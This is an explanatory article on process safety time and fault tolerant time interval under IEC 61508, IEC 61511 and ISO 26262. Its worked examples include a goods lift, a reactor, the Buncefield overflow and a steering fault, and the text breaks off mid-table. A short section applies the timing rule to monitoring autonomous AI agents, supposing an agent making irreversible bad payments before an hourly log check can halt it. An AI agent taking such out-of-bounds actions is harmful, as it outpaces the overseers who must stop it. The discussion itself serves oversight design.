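# Fault tolerant time interval and process safety time, and what they would require of oversight for autonomous AI agents

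## The rule that a fault must be handled before it does harm

Process safety time and fault tolerant time interval are engineering terms for nearly the same quantity, the time between a dangerous fault and the harm that follows if nothing intervenes. When something breaks in a chemical plant, a machine or a car, the harm often takes time to develop because pressure has to build up, a motor has to gather speed, or the car has to drift out of its lane. A protective system can act during that interval, and its designers have to show that it will finish acting before the interval ends.

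The idea belongs to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005). A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time is functional safety. Better insulation could protect against the same overheating, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input. The speed of the response matters only where something has to sense a danger and then act on it. The IEC treats functional safety as one method among several and gives first importance to designs that remove the hazard.

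### A motor that runs too fast

A common illustration is a motor that exceeds its safe speed. *The Importance of Time*, a post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a large motor controlled by a variable speed drive, with a separate safety system that monitors the speed. Suppose this motor lowers the platform of a goods lift.

A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. In the lift, the drive loses its speed signal and turns the motor faster and faster. The hazardous event is the point at which the dangerous condition can hurt people or cause the loss that the designers want to prevent. In the lift, this is when the platform strikes the bottom of the shaft. The safety function is the combination of sensor, logic and actuator that detects the condition and deals with it. In the lift, these are a second speed sensor, a small controller that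 compares the speed with a limit, and a brake. The brake brings the lift to its safe state, a condition with no unreasonable risk, which for a lift means standing still. Stopping is not always safe, and the Analog Devices engineer makes an exception for a motor on an aeroplane in flight. IEC counts everything from the sensor to the final actuator as part of the safety system, including any critical action by a human operator, so if a person has to press the button that sets the brake, the time they take counts too.

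Some invented figures show how the time adds up. Left alone, the platform would hit the bottom 6 seconds after the fault. The motor needs 2 seconds to pass the speed limit, and the sensor and controller need another 0.2 seconds to register that it has. The brake then takes 1.5 seconds to bring the platform to rest. The detection time, from the fault to its detection, is 2.2 seconds. The reaction time, from detection to the safe state, is 1.5 seconds. Together they make a handling time of 3.7 seconds, against an available time of 6. Available time serves here as the common name for what the plant standards call process safety time and the vehicle standard calls the fault tolerant time interval. The rule is then short:

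detection time + reaction time < available time

The clock starts at the fault, and more than half of the lift's handling time passes before the safety function has anything to respond to. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides from the automation company Honeywell, divides the timeline in the same way. The failure is followed by a delay before the safety function is needed, then by the response times of the sensor, the logic and the actuator in turn, and finally by the safe state. A function with a fast sensor and a fast brake can therefore still miss the deadline if its designers set the speed limit too high, because the motor reaches the limit too late.

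For some machines, the available time can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The Analog Devices post describes a robot that works without a cage and has to stop before an approaching person can reach it. Machine safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Someone who crosses a boundary 2 metres away would arrive in 1.25 seconds, ignoring the robot's movement and the reach of an arm, so the robot has to detect the person and brake to a stop within that time. If this takes 2 seconds, the boundary has to move out to 3.2 metres. A designer who cannot shorten the handling time can sometimes lengthen the available time, in this case by using more floor space.

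### Worst cases, not averages

Each term on the left of the inequality is the longest time a part could take. The Analog Devices engineer insists that the sum use the maximum guaranteed response times, never a statistical combination of them. If three parts of a safety function have maximum delays of 100, 200 and 200 milliseconds, the sum is 500 milliseconds. Engineers who combine independent variations often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, reasoning that all the parts are unlikely to run late together. That method gives only 300 milliseconds. It would be a sensible estimate for an ordinary day, but a safety function must also work when all the parts run late, since a single late stop is enough to injure someone.

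Measurement cannot replace this calculation. The post cites a rule from IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety communication over networks, under which measured times serve only to check that the calculated worst case is plausible. Even if a thousand test stops average 250 milliseconds, the slowest stop that the design permits could take much longer. The worst case must also cover ageing and a fault that occurs just after an automatic check and so waits for the next one. In the post's motor example, the designers leave some margin for brakes that weaken with age. If the brake of the goods lift wears, without breaking, until it needs 4 seconds, the handling time rises to 6.2 seconds and the lift no longer meets the rule.

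### Reliable and still too slow

IEC distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it. Its example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Lifting the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within 1 second. These figures describe what the function must do. How likely it must be to work depends on how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and on how often somebody lifts the cover.

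Engineers express that certainty as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 for the highest risks, as The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time it has to act. Each higher level lowers that range tenfold.

This scale does not take speed into account, as Goteti's worked example shows. A pressure vessel has a normal pressure of 3 bar and a maximum of 5. A safety function shuts off the inflow when the pressure passes 3.75 bar, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4. Pressure control fails about once in ten years, and the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred. To meet the target of one explosion in 100,000 years, the safety function may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred, which calls for SIL 2. Goteti then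 adds up the failures of the sensor, the logic and the shut-off valve that automatic checks would miss. With a manual test once a year, the total probability of failure is 0.0555, which meets only SIL 1, and the shut-off valve accounts for nine tenths of it. With a monthly test, the total falls below 0.005, which meets SIL 2.

The inputs to this calculation are failure rates and test intervals. A valve that takes a minute to close gets the same SIL as one that takes a second, if they fail equally often. Whether a trip at 3.75 bar comes early enough depends on how fast the pressure climbs towards 5 bar and how long the valve takes to close, but neither affects the calculated probability.

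If a function works every time but finishes too late, its specification is wrong. IEC includes incorrect specifications among the causes of dangerous failure. Goteti classes them as systematic failures, along with software bugs and bad hardware design, and knows of no mathematical model for failures of this kind. The probabilities behind a SIL cover only random hardware failures, so a high SIL is no evidence that the function meets its time limit, and an engineer has to check that separately.

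### The standards and their editions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. IEC's examples include the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, railway signals and anti-lock brakes. IEC wrote the standard partly for direct use and partly as a basis for standards in particular sectors. As sector standards have multiplied, the 61508 Association, an industry group, sees IEC 61508 as mainly for developing products such as programmable controllers and process instruments, and for niche applications without their own standard.

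IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries, where plants handle materials under pressure or at high temperature. Its term for a safety function is safety instrumented function, and like IEC 61508 it uses the term process safety time. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems in series production road vehicles other than mopeds. It uses the term fault tolerant time interval. The Analog Devices engineer considers the two times similar and regrets that the standards bodies did not settle on one vocabulary.

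Goteti classes IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as performance-based standards. They set goals and methods for showing that a system meets those goals, whereas a prescriptive code, such as the American fire alarm code NFPA 72, specifies materials and procedures. The 1 second for the blade therefore comes from analysing that machine, and a different machine would have a different figure. This gives designers freedom, but the whole calculation depends on a correct estimate of the available time.

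The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, which IEC (2010) published on 30 April 2010. Part 1 of IEC 61511, which contains the requirements, is still the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment. The pack named IEC 61511:2026 SER, which IEC (2026) began to sell on 13 February 2026, is a bundle of existing parts rather than a new edition.

Accounts of the schedule for the third edition of IEC 61508 disagree. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the draft for voting in early 2026 and the finished edition in early 2027. The first date cannot be right, because IEC circulated the draft on 14 February 2025 and closed the vote on 9 May 2025, according to the cover page of the draft definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The Serbian standards institute's IEC record for part 1 gives the same closing date. The Albanian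 standards body's IEC record dates the final draft of part 2 to 29 May 2026. The latest entries, in the Genorma catalogue's project records for IEC (2026), show the final vote on part 1 closing on 13 November 2026, with the edition still in development. Publication in early 2027 fits that sequence, although the catalogue text already uses the number IEC 61508-1:2026.

ISO 26262 is further from a new edition, and the 2018 edition remains in force. According to the Serbian institute's records, the third edition's vocabulary part, which will define the fault tolerant time interval, was a working draft at ISO in March 2026, and the ISO ballot on part 8, on supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. In January 2024, the safety company UL forecast in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the release would not come until sometime in 2027.

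Two of the planned changes to IEC 61508 are relevant to the time limit. Part 2 would add requirements for diagnostic functions, the automatic checks that reveal faults. Part 1 would clarify its scope on human factors, security and artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. The related requirements would cover only hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest.

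### AI agents under supervision

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on software, accounts or equipment without a person approving each one. It might change a company's program code, run it, send messages and make purchases over minutes or days. To oversee it, a person or system must do the job of the lift's safety function by observing the agent's actions, usually through a log, judging whether any of them is out of bounds, and halting the agent or cutting off its access. Each step takes time, and the agent keeps working in the meantime unless it has to wait for the judgement. Some actions do little lasting damage, such as deleting a file that a backup can restore. Others are irreversible, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo their effects, as when a thief has already withdrawn a payment or a stranger has already read a secret.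 A monitor that checks the log once an hour might recognise every bad payment, but only after the money has gone.

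## Process safety time: how long a plant allows

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 define process safety time differently, and many engineers use the term in a sense that matches neither standard. The definitions differ on when the period starts and when it ends. The difference may be too small to matter for a tank that takes all night to fill, but for a reactor that overheats in 15 minutes, it can determine whether the plant orders a valve that is fast enough.

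### When the clock stops

In IEC 61508, process safety time starts when a failure in the equipment or its control system could lead to a hazardous event. It ends at "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event, according to the definition quoted in the Analog Devices post. In IEC 61511, it starts at the same point but ends at the hazardous event itself, assuming the safety function does nothing. A failure occurs when a component stops doing its job. A worn bearing in a pump is a fault that may have existed for weeks, but process safety time starts only when the pump stops.

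*Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process safety consultancy Primatech, lists process safety time among the terms the standard first defined in its second edition, published in 2016. IEC added a note that the time is a property of the process only. The safety function has to finish early enough to allow for any process lag, the delay between an action and its effect on the process. IEC's example is the cooling of a vessel, which takes some time after cooling starts.

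The two definitions differ by the process lag. IEC 61511 includes the lag in the process safety time, so an engineer has to count it as part of the handling time. IEC 61508 ends the process safety time when the action must be complete, so the lag is already excluded. Either definition works if the lag is subtracted exactly once. An engineer who compares the longer IEC 61511 figure only with a valve's closing time has not subtracted the lag at all.

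It is also hard to say exactly when the hazardous event occurs. IEC 61511 now defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, whereas the first edition used the term without defining it. According to the consultancy Primatech, there is no unique way to define a hazardous event. In an overheating reactor, the event could be the moment the vessel exceeds its design pressure, the moment it ruptures, or the moment the escaping gas ignites. Each choice gives a different process safety time for the same reactor and the same failure.

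Published glossaries add to the confusion. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, publishes a glossary that defines process safety time as ending at the hazardous event, as IEC 61511 does, but cites part 2 of IEC 61508 as the source. The IEC 61508 definition is in part 4 and has an earlier endpoint. An engineer working to IEC 61508 who relied on the glossary would therefore get a later deadline than the standard allows.

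### A reactor that loses its cooling

An invented reactor illustrates the differences. It runs at 150 °C, and a pump circulates coolant to remove the heat of the reaction. The pump fails at minute 0. Coolant that is already moving keeps the temperature steady for 2 minutes, and then the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute. The vessel ruptures at 195 °C. A safety function monitors the temperature and, at a trip point of 165 °C, opens a valve that lets in a cold quench liquid to stop the reaction.

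After the flat period, the temperature takes 5 minutes to rise 15 °C to the trip point, so the vessel reaches 165 °C at minute 7. Without intervention, the temperature rises 45 °C in the 15 minutes after the flat period, and the vessel ruptures at minute 17. The process safety time under IEC 61511 is therefore 17 minutes.

Two delays shorten the time available to the equipment. The sensor sits in a thermowell, a closed metal tube that protects it from the vessel's contents, and heat takes time to pass through the metal. If the reading lags by 1 minute, the sensor registers 165 °C at minute 8, when the vessel is already at 168 °C. The quench liquid takes 3 minutes to work, so the valve must be open by minute 14. That leaves 6 minutes for the controller and the valve to act.

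In terms of the earlier rule, the detection time is 8 minutes, and the reaction time is the time the controller and valve take plus 3 minutes for the quench. Their sum must stay below 17 minutes, which again leaves 6 minutes for the controller and valve. The count can start at the pump failure or at the trip, provided that both sides of the inequality start from the same moment.

### When the clock starts

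Many practitioners want a number that applies directly to the equipment, so they start counting at the trip point. An article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025), about a project by the engineering contractor Fluor, splits the process safety time into two parts. The time to trip runs from the failure until the process reaches the trip point, and the available response time runs from there to the limit that the process must not pass. In the reactor, these are 7 and 10 minutes. The split keeps the IEC 61511 definition and shows that 7 of the 17 minutes pass before the safety function has to act.

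Older IEC guidance also measured response time from the trip point, though it didn't name the interval. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reprints IEC's 2003 guide to the first edition of IEC 61511, gives the example of a function that closes a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. The example just above it is a safety function that prevents the pressure in the same vessel from exceeding 100 bar. If both described one design, the valve would start to close only when the pressure had already reached the limit. IEC probably meant the examples only to illustrate two definitions, but they show that a precise response time can still leave no room between the trip point and the limit.

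Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, wants the standard to change. In a podcast of 20 January 2025, he says it now requires engineers to state how fast each safety function must respond to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. He objects that part of that time passes before the function detects a need to act. His example is also a reactor that loses its coolant pump. Minutes can go by while the coolant runs down, the temperature climbs through its normal range and the thermowell warms up. He thinks engineers should not count those minutes as time available for the response.

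The committee has discussed maximum equipment response time, or MERT, as the replacement. Marszal says that other standards already use the concept, including the IEC machinery standard. In his reactor, the MERT starts when the temperature inside the thermowell is high enough to activate the function, and it ends when the pressure bursts the vessel. He would then divide it among the sensor, the logic and the valve, because a valve supplier needs a figure for the valve.

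The table applies each way of counting to the invented reactor, with rupture as the limit throughout. It treats the IEC 61508 action as complete once the quench valve is open.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fails (minute 0) | Vessel ruptures (minute 17) | 17 min | IEC 61511 |
| Pump fails (minute 0) | Valve must be open (minute 14) | 14 min | IEC 61508 |
| Vessel reaches 165 °C (minute 7) | Vessel ruptures (minute 17) | 10 min | Available response time in PTQ |
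| Sensor reads 165 °C (minute 8) | Vessel ruptures (minute 17) | 9 min | MERT as Kenexis describes it |
| Sensor reads 165 °C (minute 8) | Valve must be open (minute 14) | 6 min | Time left for controller and valve |

Engineers make errors when they use a number from one row as if it came from another. If a specification gives the controller and valve 12 minutes to respond because 12 is less than 17, they would start at minute 8 and finish at minute 20, 3 minutes after the rupture. In the opposite mistake, an engineer is given the 10 minutes after the trip, labelled "process safety time", and subtracts the 7 minutes to the trip a second time. That leaves 3 minutes, and the plant pays for a faster valve than it needs.

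The MERT in Marszal's example is much closer to what a designer needs, but it is too long for this reactor because it extends to the rupture without subtracting the 3 minutes the quench takes to work. A designer using it would still have to account for that process lag.

There is also a case for keeping the longer time, because only a function that measures temperature loses the 7 minutes before the trip. A flow meter on the coolant line might detect the stopped pump within half a minute, leaving the controller and valve about 13 minutes instead of 6. Designers can use process safety time to work out how much time an earlier measurement could gain, while MERT gives the deadline for the equipment once they have chosen the measurement and trip point. The flow meter would miss a reactor that overheated for some other reason while the coolant kept flowing, so a plant might well want both instruments.

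It is unclear whether the committee will drop the term "process safety time" altogether. The podcast's introduction says the committee is retiring it, but Marszal says first that the committee had to abandon the term and then that it will keep it because so many people use it. Most plausibly, the definition would stay, while the requirement on response time would refer to MERT. Marszal says the committee discussed this at a meeting in Houston, in November 2024 as far as he remembers, and he hoped for a new edition in 2026.

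That edition has not appeared, and no public draft of IEC 61511 seems to use the new term. The committee may have a draft that outsiders cannot see, so the proposal may still be under consideration. According to The 61508 Association, the same IEC subcommittee, SC 65A, is responsible for both the IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 families of standards. IEC circulated draft definitions for IEC 61508 in 2025, and their list of main changes mentions neither process safety time nor MERT. The list does mention unspecified clarifications of definitions, which could include new wording. For now, the requirement that Marszal criticises remains in force.

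### Distance divided by rate

The calculation behind the reactor example works for any quantity that moves steadily towards a limit:

available time = initial delay + (limit − starting value) ÷ rate of change

For the reactor, the process safety time is 2 + (195 − 150) ÷ 3, or 17 minutes. The time after the trip is calculated from the trip point instead of the starting value, without the initial delay, which gives (195 − 165) ÷ 3, or 10 minutes. It does not depend on how hot the reactor was when the pump failed. If the reactor had been running at 160 °C, the process safety time would fall to 13.7 minutes, but the time after the trip would still be 10 minutes. This is another practical argument for counting from the trip, because a plant does not always run at its normal temperature.

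The sensor's delay also causes an error in its reading. If the temperature is rising at 3 °C a minute, a sensor that runs 1 minute behind reads 3 °C too low. The 1-minute delay is an invented figure, longer than the typical thermowell response times in PTQ, which range from 5 to 40 seconds. But if the temperature were rising at 30 °C a minute, even a 40-second delay would make the reading 20 °C too low, and the function would not trip until the actual temperature was 20 °C above the trip point.

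A steady rise in temperature is the assumption most likely to fail in a reactor. Many reactions release heat faster as they get hotter, and Kenexis warns of self-accelerating decomposition. Suppose the temperature is still rising by 3 °C a minute at 165 °C, but the rate doubles with every further 10 °C. The first 10 °C after the trip then take 2.4 minutes, the next 10 take 1.2 and the last 10 take 0.6. The vessel ruptures 4.2 minutes after reaching the trip point, not 10 as it would at a steady rate. The sensor delay and the quench take up 4 of those minutes, which leaves about 12 seconds for the controller and valve. An engineer who assumed that the rate at the trip point stayed constant would specify a valve that is far too slow.

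For this reason, many modern projects use a dynamic simulation, a computer model that follows temperatures, pressures and flows through time after a failure. PTQ reports that engineers now often use these simulations to find the time to trip, the available response time and the process safety time. A simulation can handle a changing rate, but any error in the reaction data or the choice of starting failure carries through to the result.

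A single hazardous event can have several causes, each with its own process safety time. The reactor might also overheat because a feed valve sticks open and too much reactant enters. If the temperature then rises at 6 °C a minute, the vessel ruptures 5 minutes after the trip point. The sensor and the quench need 4 of those minutes, which leaves 1 for the controller and quench valve. The same safety function has to deal with both failures, so it has to meet the shorter time. If the feed valve sticks while the pump is also down, and the two rates add up to 9 °C a minute, the vessel ruptures 3.3 minutes after the trip point, too soon for the quench to work even if its valve opened instantly. EEMUA notes in its definition that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst case conditions. It doesn't specify which combinations of failures belong in the worst case, and that choice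 can matter more than the speed of any component.

The limit is often less certain than the rate. Few plant owners know the exact temperature at which their vessel would burst, and it may change as the vessel corrodes. The practice in PTQ is to end the process safety time when the process reaches the equipment's design conditions or, for a liquid, when the vessel is completely full or empty. If the design limit of the invented reactor were 180 °C, the process safety time would be 12 minutes, with 5 minutes left after the trip. The vessel might well survive another 5 minutes, but the designer would not rely on it.

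Engineers choosing the limit have to look beyond the equipment that the safety function protects most directly. Fluor's project was a heat and power plant at a British refinery, where stations reduce the pressure of the steam and cool it with a water spray. If the spray fails, steam that is too hot flows into the pipes. The new pipes had a design temperature of 480 °C, but they joined existing carbon steel pipes with a design temperature of 280 °C, which overheating would weaken. The engineers therefore calculated the process safety time for the older pipes. If they had used the new pipes' limit, the steam could have exceeded the older pipes' limit by 200 °C within the calculated time.

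Process safety time varies widely from one plant to another. Kenexis says that most safety functions in the process industries can act much faster than their deadline requires, and its general specification is a response within 10 seconds. An exception is a compressor that runs too fast, which may allow only a second or two.

### The tank that overflowed at Buncefield

There was plenty of time to act at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, where a petrol tank overflowed on Sunday 11 December 2005. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in England and Wales and consists of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. At 18:50 on Saturday, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 on Sunday, the reading on the tank's level gauge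 stopped rising, although the tank kept filling. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapour cloud had grown to about 360 metres across before people outside the site and waiting tanker drivers noticed it. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately.

The stuck gauge kept three alarms from sounding, because all three depended on its reading, which stayed below their set points. The control room staff were used to relying on the alarms, so nothing prompted the supervisor to stop the flow. The tank also had an independent high-level switch above the alarm levels, which should have automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm. The switch did not register the petrol either, so the automatic shutdown never began.

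The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear, and the contractor who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in a position that disabled the switch, or fall into it. IEC 61511 counts process safety time from a failure in the process or its ordinary control system, so it would start when the gauge stuck, not when the padlock was left off. Because the padlock was missing, no automatic protection was left by then.

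The tank allowed at least 2 hours and 15 minutes after its gauge stuck. According to the investigation board's early figures, reported in Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the tank was filling at 550 cubic metres an hour and should have been full by 05:20. That rate implies it still had room for a little over 1,200 cubic metres when the gauge stuck, about a fifth of its capacity. According to the later official report, petrol was overflowing by 05:37. The 17-minute difference is small compared with the whole interval, and an engineer setting a deadline would use the earlier time.

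The staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck intermittently since maintenance in August 2005. According to a diagram of the causes by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, they used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks. This is the distance-divided-by-rate calculation done by hand, and it works only if the rate is known. The Competent Authority said that control room staff had little control over the flow or timing of deliveries through two of the site's three pipelines, and no easy access to the information they needed.

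The gauge system also had a function that could have shown the problem much closer to 03:05. Operators could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system would raise an alarm if the measured level disagreed, for example if the level stood still while the tank was supposed to be filling. The Joint Research Centre found that staff had apparently not set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night. Like a flow meter on the invented reactor, it could have saved most of the time that the level alarms needed before they could respond.

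The process safety time depends on which event counts as hazardous. Under IEC 61511, the overflow counts because spilled petrol can cause harm, so the process safety time was about two and a half hours. Counting to the explosion would add at least 24 minutes, but that extra time was of little use for preventing harm. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, and the Competent Authority thinks the spark probably came from the firewater pump, which the fire alarm had started. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

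## Fault tolerant time interval: how long a vehicle allows

The petrol tank at Buncefield allowed more than two hours. A steering fault on a motorway may allow less than a second, depending on the car's speed and its position in the lane. ISO 26262 therefore ties the available time to the driving situation. Its 2018 edition defines the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the minimum time between a fault in an item and a possible hazardous event, assuming that no safety mechanism acts. An item is a system, or a group of systems, that provides a function of the whole vehicle. Texas Instruments' microcontroller manual, *Safety Manual for TMS320F2838xD and TMS320F2838xS* (2022), gives power steering as an example of an item. A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects faults or limits their effects, as the speed sensor, controller and brake do on the goods lift.

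ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with a driving situation. The guidelines in part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) give the example of a car that starts to jerk just as it sets off across an intersection. The same jerking in an empty car park would hardly matter. The hazardous event comes before any crash, and there may be no crash at all if other drivers brake or swerve in time or nobody is in the way. The FTTI can therefore end some time before anyone gets hurt.

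### What changed from the 2011 edition

The 2011 edition defined the FTTI as the time for which one or more faults could be present in a system before a hazardous event occurred. An engineer could read that as a typical time instead of the shortest one. The definition also didn't specify whether the safety mechanisms were working, and if they worked well, the hazardous event might never occur. The 2018 edition uses the minimum time and assumes that the safety mechanisms do nothing. It also replaces "system" with "item", so the interval now applies to a function of the vehicle instead of to any assembly of sensor, controller and actuator.

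The vocabulary grew from 142 terms to 185 between the editions, according to *ISO 26262 第 2 版 解説書*, the Japanese Standards Association's guide to the second edition. Its vocabulary chapter individually explains only the three terms that concern the whole standard, one of which is the FTTI. A comparison of the two texts by ISO shows that the 2011 edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, while the definition now also has to work for a loaded truck.

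The 2018 edition also names each part of the handling time. If the vehicle cannot reach a safe state directly, the reaction may end in emergency operation, a limited mode that keeps the vehicle acceptably safe for a stated time.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Property of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) | Fault occurs | Hazardous event becomes possible | The vehicle function and its safety goal |
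| Fault detection time interval | Fault occurs | Safety mechanism detects it | The safety mechanism |
| Fault reaction time interval | Safety mechanism detects the fault | Safe state or emergency operation | The safety mechanism |
| Fault handling time interval | Fault occurs | Safe state or emergency operation | The safety mechanism |

As with the goods lift, a safety mechanism is fast enough if its handling interval is shorter than the FTTI. This comparison is useful only if engineers work out the two figures separately. *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations*, a glossary from the chip technology company Arteris, describes the FTTI as the time between a fault and the point when the system can move to a safe state, which is the handling interval. An engineer who followed the glossary and measured that a mechanism takes 300 milliseconds would record that as the FTTI, and would have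 no deadline to test the mechanism against.

### Why a component has no FTTI of its own

A fault usually starts in a small part and spreads to the system around it. ISO explains that a failure of a component counts as a fault of the item it belongs to, and that an item's failure becomes a hazard only if the surroundings allow it to contribute to an accident. How long this takes depends on how the vehicle uses the component. Suppose a speed sensor starts to report half the true speed. If the car uses the signal only for the dashboard, nothing happens until the driver reads the wrong speed and acts on it. If the cruise control also uses the signal, the engine may start to accelerate the car almost at once.

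The sensor's maker therefore cannot state an FTTI, but it can state how quickly the sensor detects its own faults. ISO 26262 allows the vehicle's designers to set a maximum handling time for a component, which they derive from the FTTI of the function, and to specify the state the component must reach afterwards.

Plant engineers can often avoid this complication. According to ISO, the industrial plants IEC 61508 was written for can have a separate protection system, whereas a car's safety depends on the behaviour of its control systems. ISO 26262 therefore starts from a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle that comes out of the hazard analysis. One goal can cover several hazards, so its FTTI is the shortest among all the hazardous events concerned.

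ISO's example of a safety goal is that an airbag inflates only in a crash that requires it. A fault that fires the airbag by mistake leaves almost no time to detect it and react, because inflation cannot be reversed. ISO's sample design uses two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, and the airbag inflates only if both circuits close. One faulty sensor therefore cannot fire it, and the car has time to find the faulty part. In general, when the FTTI is close to zero, the design has to prevent a single fault from having any effect.

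### The shortest time over all situations

ISO notes that a failure in the brake system may cause no hazardous event until the driver brakes. On a quiet motorway that could take 40 minutes. The FTTI doesn't include those 40 minutes, because it is a minimum over driving situations, and the driver might already be braking when the fault occurs or start just after.

*ISO26262*, a blog post by an engineer, divides the interval into the time for the fault to change the vehicle's behaviour, which depends on the design of the item, and the time for that behaviour to meet a dangerous situation, which depends on the road and the people on it. In the post's example, an instrument panel shows the wrong speed. The screen refreshes 60 times a second, so the wrong number appears within about 0.02 seconds. The engineer assumes that the driver looks at it half a second later and brakes suddenly, which gives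 an FTTI of 0.52 seconds.

The post then checks the figure against a collision. If a second car follows 10 metres behind and keeps its speed while the first brakes at about 4.5 metres per second squared, the gap closes in 2.1 seconds. The author concludes that 0.52 seconds is reasonable. The figure is cautious in one respect, because the interval ends when the driver brakes, 2.1 seconds before the cars would touch. But the half second is a normal time between glances, and a driver who happened to be looking at the panel when the number changed could react sooner, so a strict reading of the definition would give a shorter interval. Ending the interval at the collision instead would lengthen it from 0.52 to about 2.6 seconds, a much larger change than any detail of the screen makes.

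### How engineers find the number

Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, observe that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and divide up the FTTI but offers very little guidance on how. Their own process, which runs through the whole safety development of a vehicle, identifies the timing constraints and turns them into requirements that keep the vehicle from violating its safety goals. They treat the FTTI as the time until a safety goal is violated, a common shorthand that differs slightly from the 2018 definition, which uses the time until a hazardous event could occur. If the goal is "no unintended acceleration", the car could violate it as soon as the engine delivers too much torque, but a hazardous event also requires a situation in which that torque is dangerous. The shorthand can therefore give a shorter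 time for the same fault.

Finding the interval starts with the hazard analysis. Engineers take a function of the vehicle and ask how it could go wrong, using guide words such as "excessive", "lost", "reversed" and "late". For power steering, lost assistance makes the wheel heavy, while reversed assistance turns the car the wrong way. These hazards have different intervals, so engineers have to determine each one separately.

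They then choose the worst credible situation for that malfunction, including the speed, road surface and traffic. Before any test, they also need to define the event that ends the interval, such as a tyre crossing the lane marking or the gap to another car falling below a certain distance. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may choose an event that suits their existing hardware.

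The next step is to inject the fault, which means causing it on purpose so that its exact start time is known. Engineers can do this without risking a car by using a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects the real electronic controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes such a rig, with a physical steering wheel and pedals. Software intercepts and changes messages on the car's internal network while the simulation runs, so nobody has to alter the controller. In one case it multiplies the vehicle speed sensor's reading by a wrong factor, which is called a gain fault. The rig records engine speed, torque, temperature and the vehicle's movement, and the experimenters compare the record with a "golden run" without any fault.

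The paper is about using language models to write test cases, but the same setup can time a fault. Comparison with the golden run shows when the vehicle starts to deviate, and the interval ends when the vehicle reaches the chosen limit. Because the FTTI is defined for the case where no safety mechanism acts, the engineers have to switch the mechanisms off to measure it. A second set of runs with the mechanisms switched on gives the handling time.

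Finally, they repeat the test in other situations and take the shortest result. The true minimum may be shorter, because fifty runs that all take longer than 0.8 seconds do not rule out a situation that takes 0.6. Simulation helps because it can easily vary the speed and the road over thousands of runs, but a calculation is also needed to show which combinations are likely to be worst.

### A steering fault on a motorway

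In an invented example of such a calculation, a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of a 3.5 metre lane, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. A power steering fault makes the steering motor turn the front wheels slightly to one side. The motor takes 0.1 seconds to build up force, and the car then follows a curve with a radius of 450 metres. The driver does nothing, and the hazardous event occurs when the side of the car crosses the lane marking.

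The plant formula divided the distance to the limit by a steady rate. Here the sideways speed keeps growing, so the formula needs a square root:

available time = initial delay + √(2 × distance to the line ÷ sideways acceleration)

The sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it is 900 ÷ 450 = 2 metres per second squared. The car takes √(2 × 0.85 ÷ 2) = 0.92 seconds to reach the line, and the delay brings the total to 1.02 seconds.

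| Situation | Distance to the line | Sideways acceleration | Available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h, middle of the lane | 0.85 m | 0.5 m/s² | 1.94 s |
| 108 km/h, middle of the lane | 0.85 m | 2 m/s² | 1.02 s |
| 108 km/h, 0.4 m off centre | 0.45 m | 2 m/s² | 0.77 s |
| 108 km/h, 0.4 m off centre and already drifting towards the line at 0.3 m/s | 0.45 m | 2 m/s² | 0.62 s |

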